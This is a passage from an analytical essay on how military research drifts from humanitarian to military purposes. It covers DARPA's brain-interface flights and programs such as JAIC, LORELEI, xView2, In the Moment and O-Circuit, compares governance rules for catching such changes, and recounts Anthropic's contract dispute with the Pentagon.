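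Scientific American reports that when a project looks unfeasible, DARPA's managers often change the criteria for success and salvage what they can. The order in which they gave up goals might be the best evidence of what they cared about most. If they dropped home use early and protected the work on controlling other machines, Jacobsen's suspicion would look much stronger. Outsiders can't easily find this out, because DARPA doesn't publish the grants it makes.

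### Watching for a change of purpose

An oversight body doesn't need those documents to act. It can compare what a project said it would do with what it is doing now, and both are easier to observe than a motive. In 2014 Scheuermann's decoder went from controlling a robotic arm to controlling an aircraft. A reviewer could have noticed this change without judging Ling's character, then asked who else might use the result and whether Scheuermann knew about those uses.

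Such a check would be useful whichever account of the motive is true. Officials with a concealed military aim would still have to run experiments that serve it, and those experiments would look different from the medical ones. Sincere officials could notice if their project was drifting from its humanitarian aim. Supporters of enhancement would have somewhere to make their case.

Checking for a change in purpose requires only a written starting purpose, which could itself be military. For example, moving an interface from analyzing images to aiming weapons would be a change worth reviewing. Howell might object that looking for a change assumes the research was innocent to begin with, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. *Can we really "forget" militarization?* (MacKenzie, Gregory and colleagues, 2019) discusses her broader argument that there was never a normal, peaceful order for the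 military to take over.

A vague starting purpose is a more serious problem. When Sanchez explained the flights to Wired, he described the research partly as a study of how the brain can operate devices. That description covers both a robotic arm and a fighter jet, so under it nothing changed in 2014. The check works only if the original purpose specifies the intended users, the device and the task.

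Motive would still matter for judging what DARPA should have told Scheuermann when she enrolled. Even if the engineers thought of the flights only later, they owed her an explanation when they did. A check on funded projects would also miss anyone who adapts the published method with other money, since the original project wouldn't have changed.

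## Has military AI research followed the same path?

Military AI research has followed part of the same path. The Pentagon has started AI projects by working on disaster relief and medical care, and it expected some of the tools to serve other military purposes. The main difference from the prosthetics work is that officials in most of the AI programs acknowledged wider military aims from the start.

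| Program | Stated helpful aim | What the teams built | Later use | Was the military aim open from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center (2019) | Fighting wildfires, maintaining helicopters | Tools to locate fires and predict breakdowns | The center made warfighting its priority in 2020, but reuse of the disaster tools is unconfirmed | Yes |
| LORELEI (2015) | Disaster relief where translation software is lacking | Software to translate and sort messages | Unclear | Yes, in general terms |
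| xView2 (2019) | Finding damaged buildings after disasters | Labeled satellite images and damage models | Disaster response | The sponsor was openly military, but the contest was about disasters |
| In the Moment (2022) | Triage of casualties | AI that copies a chosen person's priorities | Cybersecurity research | Yes |
| O-Circuit (2026) | Detecting dangerous chemicals | Nothing yet | None yet | Yes |

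### From wildfires to warfighting

In February 2019 the Pentagon formally launched the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office for spreading AI through the armed forces. Its two pilot projects were to find the edges of wildfires in video and to predict failures in H-60 helicopters. The center's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said state and federal disaster agencies had requested the wildfire project.

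Shanahan also saw a practical advantage in starting there. Federal News Network's *DoD rips wrapping paper off of new Joint AI Center* (2019) quotes him as saying that people would be "spring-loaded" to help with disaster relief, "whereas on some of the other projects they might have some concerns". He had spent the previous two years running Project Maven, which uses AI to analyze drone video. Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for that work after employees protested. Shanahan's remark is unusually direct evidence that an official valued a humanitarian project partly for the people it would attract. It also fits the CSET survey, which found AI professionals more willing to work on disaster relief than on combat headsets.

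But at the same briefing, he said the center was exploring projects on command and control for operations against rival powers. A month later he told a Senate subcommittee that the early projects "serve a dual purpose" by giving users something new and helping build the shared data and reusable tools that other military AI would need. In his written statement, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 116-502*, he said large-scale disaster work could "advance common tools, lessons, and partnerships for the benefit of many DOD missions".

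According to Shanahan's statement, the disaster project was reusing tools from the military's Project Maven. The first documented transfer was therefore from drone surveillance to firefighting, much as the first in neurotechnology was from a program about performance to one for amputees.

The center changed its priorities in 2020. In July, its acting director, Nand Mulchandani, told reporters that it was spending more on joint warfighting that fiscal year than on all its other initiatives combined (C4ISRNET, *Pentagon AI center shifts focus to joint warfighting operations*, 2020). In May, the center had awarded the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year, $800 million order for this work, though Mulchandani acknowledged that it wouldn't spend all of it. FedScoop lists "Joint Fires", which coordinates weapons to make them more lethal, among the initiative's lines of work. Mulchandani said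 the flagship project would remain under full human control.

He later told National Defense that maintenance and disaster relief had been "starter AI projects" and that their algorithms "were not that hard". So the disaster work was partly practice for harder military problems. Shanahan had told the Senate roughly the same thing.

The office's new priority doesn't show that its tools were put to new uses, though. C4ISRNET linked the shift to the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces, but it is not publicly known whether any wildfire algorithm ended up in that network. The disaster work also continued. In the U.S. Army's *DoD partners with agencies to use AI for disaster, humanitarian relief*, Mulchandani defends it by saying that the department already spends a lot of time and manpower on disasters. Munoz's *JAIC shifts focus to data management tools, infrastructure*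 describes a later shift in priority from warfighting to the data and tools that the armed forces need to develop AI.

### Messages and maps from disaster zones

DARPA's Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents program (LORELEI), which began in 2015, was meant to help when a disaster struck a place whose language had little translation software. DARPA wanted useful results within 24 hours of a new language becoming important, so evaluators tested the teams on "surprise" languages such as Uyghur. The software also had to sort messages and news reports into categories, including needs for food, water, shelter and rescue, but also civil unrest, regime change and terrorism.

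Aid workers need to know about unrest and terrorism to judge whether an area is safe. An intelligence analyst would want the same information and could use the LORELEI software unchanged. DARPA was open about this in general terms, describing local languages as important to military operations and giving disaster relief as a leading example. It is unclear whether any intelligence agency adopted the tools, so LORELEI shows only that one tool can suit both jobs.

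The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, ran two contests on satellite images. In one, the 2018 xView Challenge, competitors wrote software to recognize objects in the images. The unit told the U.S. Senate that the winning algorithm helped emergency workers find flooded areas and impassable roads after Hurricane Florence. It also said it would pass successful AI prototypes to the Joint AI Center for wider use.

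The second contest, xView2, followed in 2019 and covered only building damage. Its dataset pairs satellite images from before and after disasters and labels about 850,000 buildings on a four-step scale, from undamaged to destroyed. A typical model finds each building in the earlier image, then uses the later one to rate the damage. Relief workers have since used such models after wildfires and the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

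Armed forces do something very similar, called battle damage assessment, when they check whether a strike has destroyed its target. Engineers could retrain an xView2 model for this with images of bombed buildings. They would probably have to, because a missile can gut a building and leave most of its roof in place, and a model trained on fires and hurricanes might miss that damage. Human rights investigators could also use the retrained model to document attacks on civilians. It is unclear whether any military has adapted the xView2 models, so the evidence for claim B, that results passed to military work, is weaker here than for Scheuermann's decoder.

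### AI that copies a medic's priorities

DARPA's In the Moment program uses battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties by priority, to study when people would let AI decide for them. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022) lists combat, medical triage and disaster relief as operations that often have no single right answer. Engineers usually test AI against known answers, but that doesn't work when two experienced medics would treat different patients first. DARPA's approach was to measure how trusted people decide and build AI that decides the same way. It expected people to delegate more readily to an AI that shared their priorities.

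The researchers first choose attributes that might affect a medic's decisions. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four:

- merit focus, or how much patients' moral responsibility for the situation counts
- affiliation focus, or how much the medic favors members of his own unit
- concern for personal safety
- willingness to leave current patients to search for others

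The medics then answer questions about difficult scenarios. One scenario in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) tests attitudes to risk. Six wounded people arrive at a field hospital, and the medic can treat only three but could leave the rest to an inexperienced soldier. The answers give each medic a score on each attribute, and the scores become the AI's target.

One of DARPA's contractors explains the next step in Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option reflects an attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. With only one attribute, the AI would choose the option with the smallest value of:

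|s − t|

Here s is the option's rating and t is the target.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes a case in which a thief is more seriously injured than the person who tried to stop him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that treating the thief first has a merit rating of 0.1 and treating the other person first has a rating of 0.9.

- If the medic's target is 0.3, the distances are 0.2 and 0.6, so the AI treats the thief first.
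- If the medic's target is 0.8, the distances are 0.7 and 0.1, so the AI treats the other person first.

The AI in *ALIGN* followed written prompts instead of this calculation, but its choice changed in the same way. The ordinary version treated the thief first because of his injuries, while the version prompted to favor moral desert chose the person with more "moral merit".

The calculation is not specific to medicine. The same method could rank military actions if it were given different options and attributes, such as tolerance for risk to civilians. The language model would need suitable examples and might still rate the options badly.

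DARPA was public from the beginning about wanting the method to serve military uses beyond triage. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), said that strong proposals would rely on a theory of decision-making that applied to other important military domains, and that government partners' needs would help determine the subject of a possible third phase. DARPA also wanted AI for "human-off-the-loop" decisions, which no person would have to approve, and it ruled out systems that needed a person to make the difficult choices. In 2023, DARPA said the framework would inform future operational systems if the technology succeeded.

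### Did the medics delegate?

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. The participants compared an AI aligned with human priorities to an unaligned baseline AI. When they had to choose one to delegate to, they picked the aligned AI 85% of the time. DARPA's target for the first phase was 60%. In its call, DARPA set the second-phase target at 85% in one place and 80% in another.

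The medics had to pick one of the two, so the 85% figure doesn't mean they would hand that share of real decisions to an AI. Their trust ratings show a weaker effect. Medics seem to trust an AI somewhat more when it shares their priorities, but the correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 or 0.23, depending on the test, so alignment explained only about 5% of the variation in trust.

Copying a medic's priorities can also be the wrong goal. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can justify treating one wounded person before another. An AI that copied a medic who favored his own unit could therefore violate the Convention, even if that medic trusted it.

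British and American researchers ran similar trials at two military sites in England in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from the UK's defense research laboratory, Dstl, says participants made decisions in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They also reviewed a "medic's" choices and decided whether they would delegate to it, learning only afterward that it was an AI. This kept prejudice against AI from affecting their answers, but the trials couldn't show whether participants would delegate to a medic they knew was an AI. Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving the results, which it plans to use in wider research on how people and AI work together.

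The program has moved beyond medicine. DARPA had planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty triage, but Kitware says that phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. The company is testing AI agents that defend simulated computer networks, where they may have to choose between keeping data secret and keeping a system available. This supports claim B because a method developed for triage is now being studied for another military task. But the new task is defensive, and DARPA said from the start that it wanted wider uses. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the method to choose targets.

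It has spread to civilian problems too. The program also funded *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

DARPA gave ethics a much larger role here than in the program on faster learning, where the opening meeting had included 90 minutes on the subject. A dedicated team had to guide the researchers on ethics and law and draft a way to certify triage algorithms, including when it would be appropriate to adopt them. But DARPA also asked this team, the people best placed to warn against using the technology, to make it easier to use by recommending changes to Defense Department policy that would "best leverage" it.

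### Basic research with a battlefield in mind

The funding call for In the Moment describes it as "a basic research program", even though it seeks AI that can make battlefield decisions without human approval. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, found other calls that combine a similar label with military aims. They started with 46,175 US government funding calls, narrowed them to 9,292 from the Defense Department, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format, which date from late 2007 to late 2023.

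The researchers used three computer methods to decide what to read closely. They built a searchable database, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programs that the department reissued regularly, and used a topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to appear together. They then interpreted selected calls themselves.

Funding calls for "basic research" often tied it to military needs. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which funds university scientists, invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for historically Black colleges described artillery targeting as a possible use of research on laser sensing. Another sought an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

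The fellowship's wording on brain interfaces also changed. The 2016 call asked for interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. Later calls dropped recovery and proposed interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems. DARPA moved in the opposite direction between 2002 and 2005, when it started promising to help injured veterans. However, the 2016 call also had a non-medical aim, which was to keep soldiers mentally effective despite lack of sleep.

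Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" shelters scientists from moral questions about its military uses. Humanitarian framing could work similarly, because both give people a reason to support a project without thinking about war. But applicants could see the battlefield uses in these funding calls, so the label is more likely to mislead someone who reads only the resulting paper.

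The study is good evidence of what the department hoped to get from university research. It can't show how common battlefield aims are in basic research, because Widder and colleagues chose calls to interpret instead of counting them, and they describe their findings as "indicative". They also didn't study the contracts, and acknowledge that doing so would deepen their work. A scientist might mention artillery to win a grant for a laser sensor and then use it to study forests, while a call that mentions no military use might lead to a weapon. The researchers didn't interview scientists or reviewers either, so the study doesn't test claim C, that the framing weakened scrutiny.

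### Living neurons to guide a drone

In May 2026 DARPA's biology office asked researchers to build computers from living neurons and use them to guide drones by smell. The call, *Organoid Cytomorphic Intelligence Resulting from Convergent Understanding and Information Transfer (O-Circuit)* (2026), offers $36 million for the first two phases. Some teams would train lab-grown neurons to play a version of the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. Others would connect neurons to biological smell sensors and put them on a drone, which would have to find the source of a smell from up to 50 meters away.

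| Target | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (14 months) |
|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* score | Over 2,200 | Over 16,000 |
| Time the neurons retain the skill without training | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Number of smells detected | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy in identifying smells | Over 70% | Over 90% |
| Finding the source of a smell | With one smell (no time limit stated) | With two smells, in 15 minutes |

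According to DARPA, random play scores about 310 on this game, and an average person scores about 16,000 after two hours of training. Conventional AI passed human scores years ago, so the attraction of neurons is their low energy use. DARPA's limit of 10 milliwatt-hours a day, an average of about 0.4 milliwatts, counts only the energy the neurons consume. The equipment that keeps them alive could use far more, and the drone has to carry the neurons and sensors on board.

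In an earlier draft of the call, DARPA estimated that work would begin in November 2026. On that schedule, the first demonstrations would take place in 2028.

O-Circuit resembles the history of brain implants in that methods with partly medical origins are moving into a military program. DARPA says that interest in developing treatments, studying the brain and replacing animal experiments helped drive recent progress in growing neural tissue. But DARPA emphasizes computing in places where power is scarce or an enemy is interfering with electronics, and doesn't present O-Circuit as medicine. It could easily have emphasized protecting civilians, since the smells may include ingredients for explosives and substitutes for chemical weapons.

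The call's short ethics section requires applicants to identify the main bioethical issues their approach raises, and winning teams to update that assessment during the program. DARPA doesn't say who would judge these assessments. The call excludes research on human subjects, so most of the work would probably not need approval from the kind of board that reviewed Scheuermann's study.

### Where the comparison with neurotechnology fails

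AI research usually doesn't require surgery or patients, so its purpose is easier to change. DARPA needed an alternative to surgery before it could offer brain interfaces to healthy soldiers, but engineers can try a damage-detection model on battlefield images as soon as they have them. This raises the risk that a project will change purpose without review. But the military also has less reason to start with a humanitarian project, so officials are less likely to use a humanitarian purpose as cover. In Project Maven, for example, the Pentagon started with drone video.

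Software also costs almost nothing to copy, which raises the dual-use risk overall. The numbers in Scheuermann's decoder were useless to anyone else and needed recalibrating every day, while a trained AI model works the same way for anyone who has a copy. DARPA wanted the results of In the Moment to be "as widely available and reused as possible", and Kitware has published its code. Open code helps relief agencies and lets outsiders look for faults, but nobody can recall the copies, so a review after publication can't prevent military use.

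Companies, rather than defense agencies, now lead much of AI development. The Defense Innovation Unit told the Senate that industry paid for about 67% of all US research and development, up from 33% in 1960, while the federal share had fallen from 65% to 24%. These figures cover every field, not just AI, but the unit also said it existed partly because commercial companies were developing some of the most advanced technologies. If the Pentagon canceled all its disaster-relief AI, it could still buy software for recognizing images or translating messages. The commercial supply of AI lowers the share of the risk that comes from humanitarian defense research, but it probably raises the total, because a company can sell the military a product it developed for hospitals or offices without any public call that names the new use. Some AI companies limit military use of their models, but these limits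 are voluntary.

Few AI projects go before an ethics board. Labeling buildings in satellite images, for example, usually involves no human subjects, so it needs no board's approval. The lack of review raises the risk, but by less than it might seem, because boards are told not to consider the long-range effects of applying research results. AI projects mainly lose the other benefits of review, such as a written description of the study and a duty to seek approval before changing it. In the Moment did need ethics boards because it tested people's decisions, but the boards were responsible for protecting the medics who took part, not casualties whom a later version of the AI might rank last.

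## Which rules could catch a change of purpose in AI research?

The most direct way to catch a change of purpose is to require a new decision whenever a project changes who uses its results, whom they affect or what machine they control. Most of the rules that funders and companies have tried apply earlier or later than that. Funders set conditions before the work begins, while AI companies and export officials act when someone wants a finished product. Both can miss a project that changes direction halfway, because it can still meet its funder's original conditions and have no product yet to sell or export.

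### Civil-only funding

Under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research program for 2014 to 2020, every project had to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Applicants filled in an ethics checklist to show that their projects met this condition, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers could still develop technology that armies might want, as long as the research itself had a clear civil focus. A project to develop a decoder for a robot arm would probably have qualified.

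The Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience program, worked under this condition. Some of its researchers built open-source tools for connecting a model of the brain to a simulated or physical robot. The tools could help doctors understand Parkinson's disease and might one day improve prostheses, but they also raised concerns about military use. The funding condition did little about those concerns because it governed what the project did with EU money, and a military laboratory could adapt the software without EU funding.

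The project's own ethics group also objected that a strict division between civil and military use overlooks harm by police forces, intelligence agencies and governments. It further noted that the EU had taken its definition of dual use from export law, which deals with goods and technologies, while much of the project's research was too early to tell what products it would lead to. In response, the group held "ethics dialogues", in which scientists and ethicists discussed possible uses of tools that were still in development. Aicardi and colleagues, who took part in this work, give no example of a dialogue that stopped or redirected a tool.

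A civil-only rule can harm patients if a government applies it to a whole field. In the United States, such a rule would have barred DARPA from prosthetics research, including its support for the LUKE arm when no company would fund it.

The European Commission has since moved to relax the condition. In a January 2024 white paper, it offered the option of dropping the exclusive civil focus from parts of the next research program. In July 2025 it proposed a program starting in 2028 that would admit dual-use work. This could make applications more honest, because researchers would have less reason to leave out a military use. But a project that shifted from patients to soldiers might no longer break a funding condition, so the EU would need another way to notice the shift.

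### Naming the uses that cause concern

The proposal to replace "dual use" with specific harmful uses came from four scholars connected with the Human Brain Project. Their examples in Issues in Science and Technology show how different these uses can be:

- **Politics:** In a 2015 experiment, weak electrical stimulation of the brain reduced people's bias against outsiders. A government might use similar methods to change attitudes toward a minority or a protest movement.
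- **Security:** Police can use drugs that act on the brain to subdue people. Many hostages died of fentanyl overdoses after the 2002 siege of a Russian theater.
- **Intelligence:** Researchers with DARPA funding suggested in 2006 that a wearable medical scanner might help detect lies.
- **Military:** A person with a brain implant might control one or many distant robots.

The last example cites the Pittsburgh research that Jan Scheuermann took part in. The proposal appeared in 2018, four years after her flights, so it didn't predict them, but it shows that outsiders can identify a plausible military use from published papers, without access to a funder's plans.

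The Human Brain Project used this broader approach in its 2018 advice on responsible dual use. The approach was easy to follow, since scientists mainly had to think about more kinds of harm, but it had little force. The scholars acknowledged that nobody had shown that self-regulation could end a worrying line of research. A list of harmful uses is also weak at a defense agency, where controlling robots from a distance may be the goal. Naming that use would make the military aim clear but give DARPA no obvious reason to stop.

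### Stanford's review before funding

Researchers who apply to one of Stanford University's large AI funding programs must answer a similar question in an Ethics and Society Review before they receive a grant. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe the review's first year in *ESR* (2021). They designed it partly because ordinary ethics boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying research.

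Applicants write at least a page on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The review's designers began requiring specific design decisions because early applicants tended to name a danger and argue that it was unlikely. The funder selects proposals on scientific merit and passes them to a panel of professors. At least two panelists read each one, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel can ask for changes several times and recommend against funding, but the funder makes the final decision.

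In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked 16 teams to respond to its concerns, including all six that had applied for large grants, and eventually supported all 41. In a survey of the teams with small grants, 58% of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Some had applied to the program because it included the review, so other researchers might be less enthusiastic. The panel may have supported every proposal because it improved the weak ones or because it was too lenient, and the figures don't show which.

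The case closest to military AI was a proposal to interpret satellite images for environmental purposes. The researchers warned that authoritarian governments could use their models for mass surveillance, but thought this unlikely because such governments already had plenty of data. The researchers also promised to work only on environmental uses. The panelists replied that naming a possible misuse doesn't by itself "carry teeth", but they let the project go ahead without requiring an answer. The researchers' promise covered only their own work, so it wouldn't bind anyone who copied the models.

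The review appears to burden research only modestly. The funder had to allow extra time before announcing grants, and most teams with small grants passed the review in the first round. But the review is designed around the original proposal. The panel planned to look at each project again once a year, when the researchers reported to their funder. A team could change its software's purpose and finish the experiments before the next report.

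### A new decision when the purpose changes

A funder could catch a change of purpose by requiring approval before it happens. The version of this rule described here is hypothetical, made for this comparison, but it draws on two existing rules.

Two rules could catch a change of purpose. One is the requirement that researchers get an ethics board's approval before changing a study. The other is purpose limitation in European data protection law, which requires organizations that collect sensitive data to specify what it is for when people consent. Ienca, Fins and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data*, think purpose limitation is very hard to apply to brain recordings. Current tools can't separate the signals needed for one purpose from everything else in the recording. The law also makes exceptions for research and doesn't cover anonymized data, even though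 someone may later work out whose brain it came from. These problems are a reason to apply the rule to the project as well as the data, since reviewers can observe a project's purpose.

At the start of a project, the researchers would record three things:

- **The user:** who will operate the system, such as a paralyzed patient or a soldier.
- **The target population:** whom the system is meant to help or act on, such as disaster victims or enemy troops.
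- **The controlled device:** what the system operates, such as a robot arm or an aircraft.

If any of these changed, the project would need a new decision before it spent money on the change. The reviewer would compare the new plan with the original record, rather than with the last approved version. Otherwise a project could move from controlling an arm to controlling a computer cursor, then a game, then an armed drone, without ever appearing to change much.

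The reviewer should work outside the program office, because managers who want a new demonstration are poorly placed to judge it. The reviewer could approve the change, require the researchers to explain it to their volunteers first, or refuse to fund it. The original work would continue during the review, so patients could keep using a robot arm while the reviewer considered a proposal involving aircraft.

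The rule would also flag harmless changes, such as connecting a patient's decoder to a wheelchair or to the quadcopter that T5 wanted to fly. One person could approve these quickly, while a panel considered any change that added a military user, vehicle or weapon. In an invented example, a funder has 100 projects, and 15 of them change purpose in a year. If 12 changes each take one reviewer an hour, and the other three each take a three-person panel four hours, the total is 12 + 36 = 48 hours of work. These numbers suggest that delay would matter more than the reviewers' salaries.

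The rule would fail if the funder accepted a vague purpose at the start. It also depends on someone reporting the change, and a team that feared a refusal might stay quiet until after the experiment.

### Civilian homes for restorative research

Governments can also fund restorative research through an agency with no military mission. The United States and Britain have both set up such agencies, modeled partly on DARPA. Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) within the health department in 2022. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 and has a £69 million program on more precise brain interfaces.

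A civilian agency has less reason than DARPA to put a patient in a simulated fighter jet. It could also keep what made DARPA useful to patients, such as managers who set a deadline and support one device until regulators approve it. Neither agency has existed long enough to show that it can do this as well as DARPA did with the LUKE arm.

Any military laboratory can still read a paper that a civilian agency funded, so separate funding doesn't keep the results separate. ARIA is also exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, so outsiders may find it harder to detect a change of purpose there than at an ordinary public body.

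Governments could also remove the separation between civilian health research and military research. Davis and colleagues, who want the United States to move faster on enhancing soldiers, suggest broadening ARPA-H's mandate to include "warfighter health enhancements". They already list the agency beside the Army and Special Operations Command in a table of US enhancement programs. If Congress broadened the mandate, a patient who volunteered for a civilian health study could contribute to a military program, and she would have less reason to suspect it than if DARPA had funded the study.

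### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI companies can limit how customers use their products, whatever the original purpose of the research. These limits matter because so much AI now comes from companies instead of publicly funded research. The most important test of them so far is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

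Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military but prohibited their use in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that the company put these limits in its contracts and built safeguards into the models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" in its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. The contract at stake was worth $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

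Anthropic refused. DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. By the department's account, it planned neither use, so the dispute was over who had the power to rule them out.

In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Department of War then ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic didn't want a role in operational decisions and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. He offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the military found a replacement.

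The courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck one down as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause important military operations to fail.

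The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for deliberate sabotage, not for a contractor that was open about its restrictions.

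The case also shows how hard it is for a company to watch for a change of purpose. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official later cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. A company can enforce limits better if it knows what its customers are doing, but here the Pentagon treated a question about use as a sign of risk.

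In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) judged that the court would probably agree, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, published on November 20. The designation the panel upheld remains in place for now.

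Anthropic kept its limits, but it says the designation that followed has cost it billions of dollars in business. The military has to replace a tool it used for intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon also announced an agreement with OpenAI within days of the refusal, so one company's limits may only change which company supplies the AI. Anthropic's two exceptions are also narrow. A military unit that adapted a medical product to rank targets for a human commander might not violate either.

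### Export controls, release limits and weapons reviews

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology cross a border. They can stop a foreign army from getting a decoder, but they don't apply when an American university shares one with an American military laboratory.

Researchers can also limit what they release, for example by publishing a paper but giving the trained model only to people who accept conditions on its use. This makes more sense for AI than for Scheuermann's decoder, since its weights were useless to anyone else. Such limits would create difficulties for aid agencies and for researchers who want to check the model for faults, while a well-funded army could probably build its own.

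The law of war provides a later check. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would be illegal. The United States hasn't joined but has a similar process. Davis and colleagues think a brain interface that controls weapons could plausibly require such a review. The reviewers would assess whether the weapon was lawful without considering whether it came from research on patients.

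### The rules applied to Scheuermann's flights

Suppose each of these rules had applied to the project that took Scheuermann from a robot arm to simulated aircraft in 2014.

| Rule | Would it have triggered? | Who would have acted? | What might patients have lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-only funding for the whole field | Yes, before the project began | The government, by keeping DARPA out | The LUKE arm and much of the money for brain-controlled arms |
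| A list of harmful uses | Yes, if it included military aircraft | DARPA | Little, unless the list covered all decoders |
| Review before funding | Perhaps, but years before the flights | A funding panel | Time before the study began |
| Review at a change of purpose | Yes, because the device changed | A reviewer outside the program office | A few weeks, or the flights themselves |
| A civilian funder | No, but the F-35 flight would have been less likely | Nobody | DARPA's money and its drive for FDA approval |
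| Developer limits | Probably not, because she used no weapons | The university or APL | Nothing |
| Export controls or limits on release | No | Nobody | Nothing, unless the team withheld its methods |

An EU-style condition on civilian research funding might not have stopped the flights either. The researchers could reasonably have described them as a test of general control or as recreation for disabled people.

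A panel reviewing the project before it began would have had some warning, because a DARPA manager had already talked publicly about flying jets by thought. But the proposal was about prosthetic arms, so the panel would have needed to know about those remarks. In 2014 the change of purpose was much easier to see. A reviewer could have asked why the team wanted an F-35 as well as a Cessna, and who had suggested it.

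The reviewer would probably have approved the flights anyway, because they posed little danger to Scheuermann, she was eager to fly, and they might lead to better controls for disabled people. So the rule might not have changed what the military learned. But it would have produced a written explanation from the time of the decision, which the argument about DARPA's motives lacks. It might also have ensured that Scheuermann heard about the possible military uses before her first session.

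### The rules applied to In the Moment

The result is different for DARPA's research on AI for triage, because the agency stated its wider military aims at the start. The patients in this case are the casualties whom the AI might help medics treat.

| Rule | Would it have triggered? | Who would have acted? | What might patients have lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil-only funding | Yes, at the start | The government, by refusing a military program | AI designed for battlefield triage |
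| A list of harmful uses | Yes, if it included battlefield decisions without human approval | DARPA | Little, if the list left triage alone |
| Review before funding | Yes | A funding panel | Some time |
| Review at a change of purpose | Yes, when the work extended to cybersecurity in 2025 | A reviewer outside the program office | Nothing, since triage research could continue |
| A civilian funder | No, but the research might have stayed with hospitals | Nobody | Easy access to military medics |
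| Developer limits | Only if the terms covered the new use | Kitware or the supplier of the language model | The tool, if the terms also ruled out triage |
| Export controls or limits on release | Perhaps, if officials considered the code sensitive | DARPA or export officials | Free code for civilian hospitals |

The reviewer would have had little reason to refuse the cybersecurity work, which was defensive and used simulated networks. A proposal to use the method to rank targets for attack would require a more important decision. The target population would then change from people the AI was meant to help to people it might help to kill. The rule would catch this change only if the original record gave the purpose as "triage of casualties", because "difficult military decisions" would cover both uses.

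Even a precise record wouldn't help much once Kitware had published its code. Another team could download it, choose new attributes and pay for the work with a different grant, and no reviewer at In the Moment would hear about it. The best time to decide about targeting was therefore before publication, when DARPA could have limited what the company released. For the flights, it was 2014, when the team wanted to connect a new device. To cover both cases, a funder would need one review before code is published and another when a team wants to connect a new device.

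### What critics would say

Those who worry about China would object that rivals won't follow these rules. This objection is serious against a complete ban on military funding, which could leave a country without a useful defense, but it is weaker against a short review. A 30-day pause in a four-year program like N3 is about 2% of its length, and the original work could continue during the pause. Even Davis and colleagues, who warn against delay, want a board to help prevent the misuse of enhancement research. They cite N3 as evidence that ethics and speed are compatible, but it is limited evidence because N3's ethics advisers had no known power to delay anything.

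Scientists might object that early research has no clear end use, and the Human Brain Project's experience supports them. A panel that tried to predict every use of a new learning algorithm would mostly be guessing. Under a change-of-purpose rule, researchers could write "none yet" as their intended use and return for a decision when they chose their first specific one. But even this would be pointless for some very general methods. An algorithm that trains any neural network faster would help both hospitals and armies, and a reviewer could do little more than record that.

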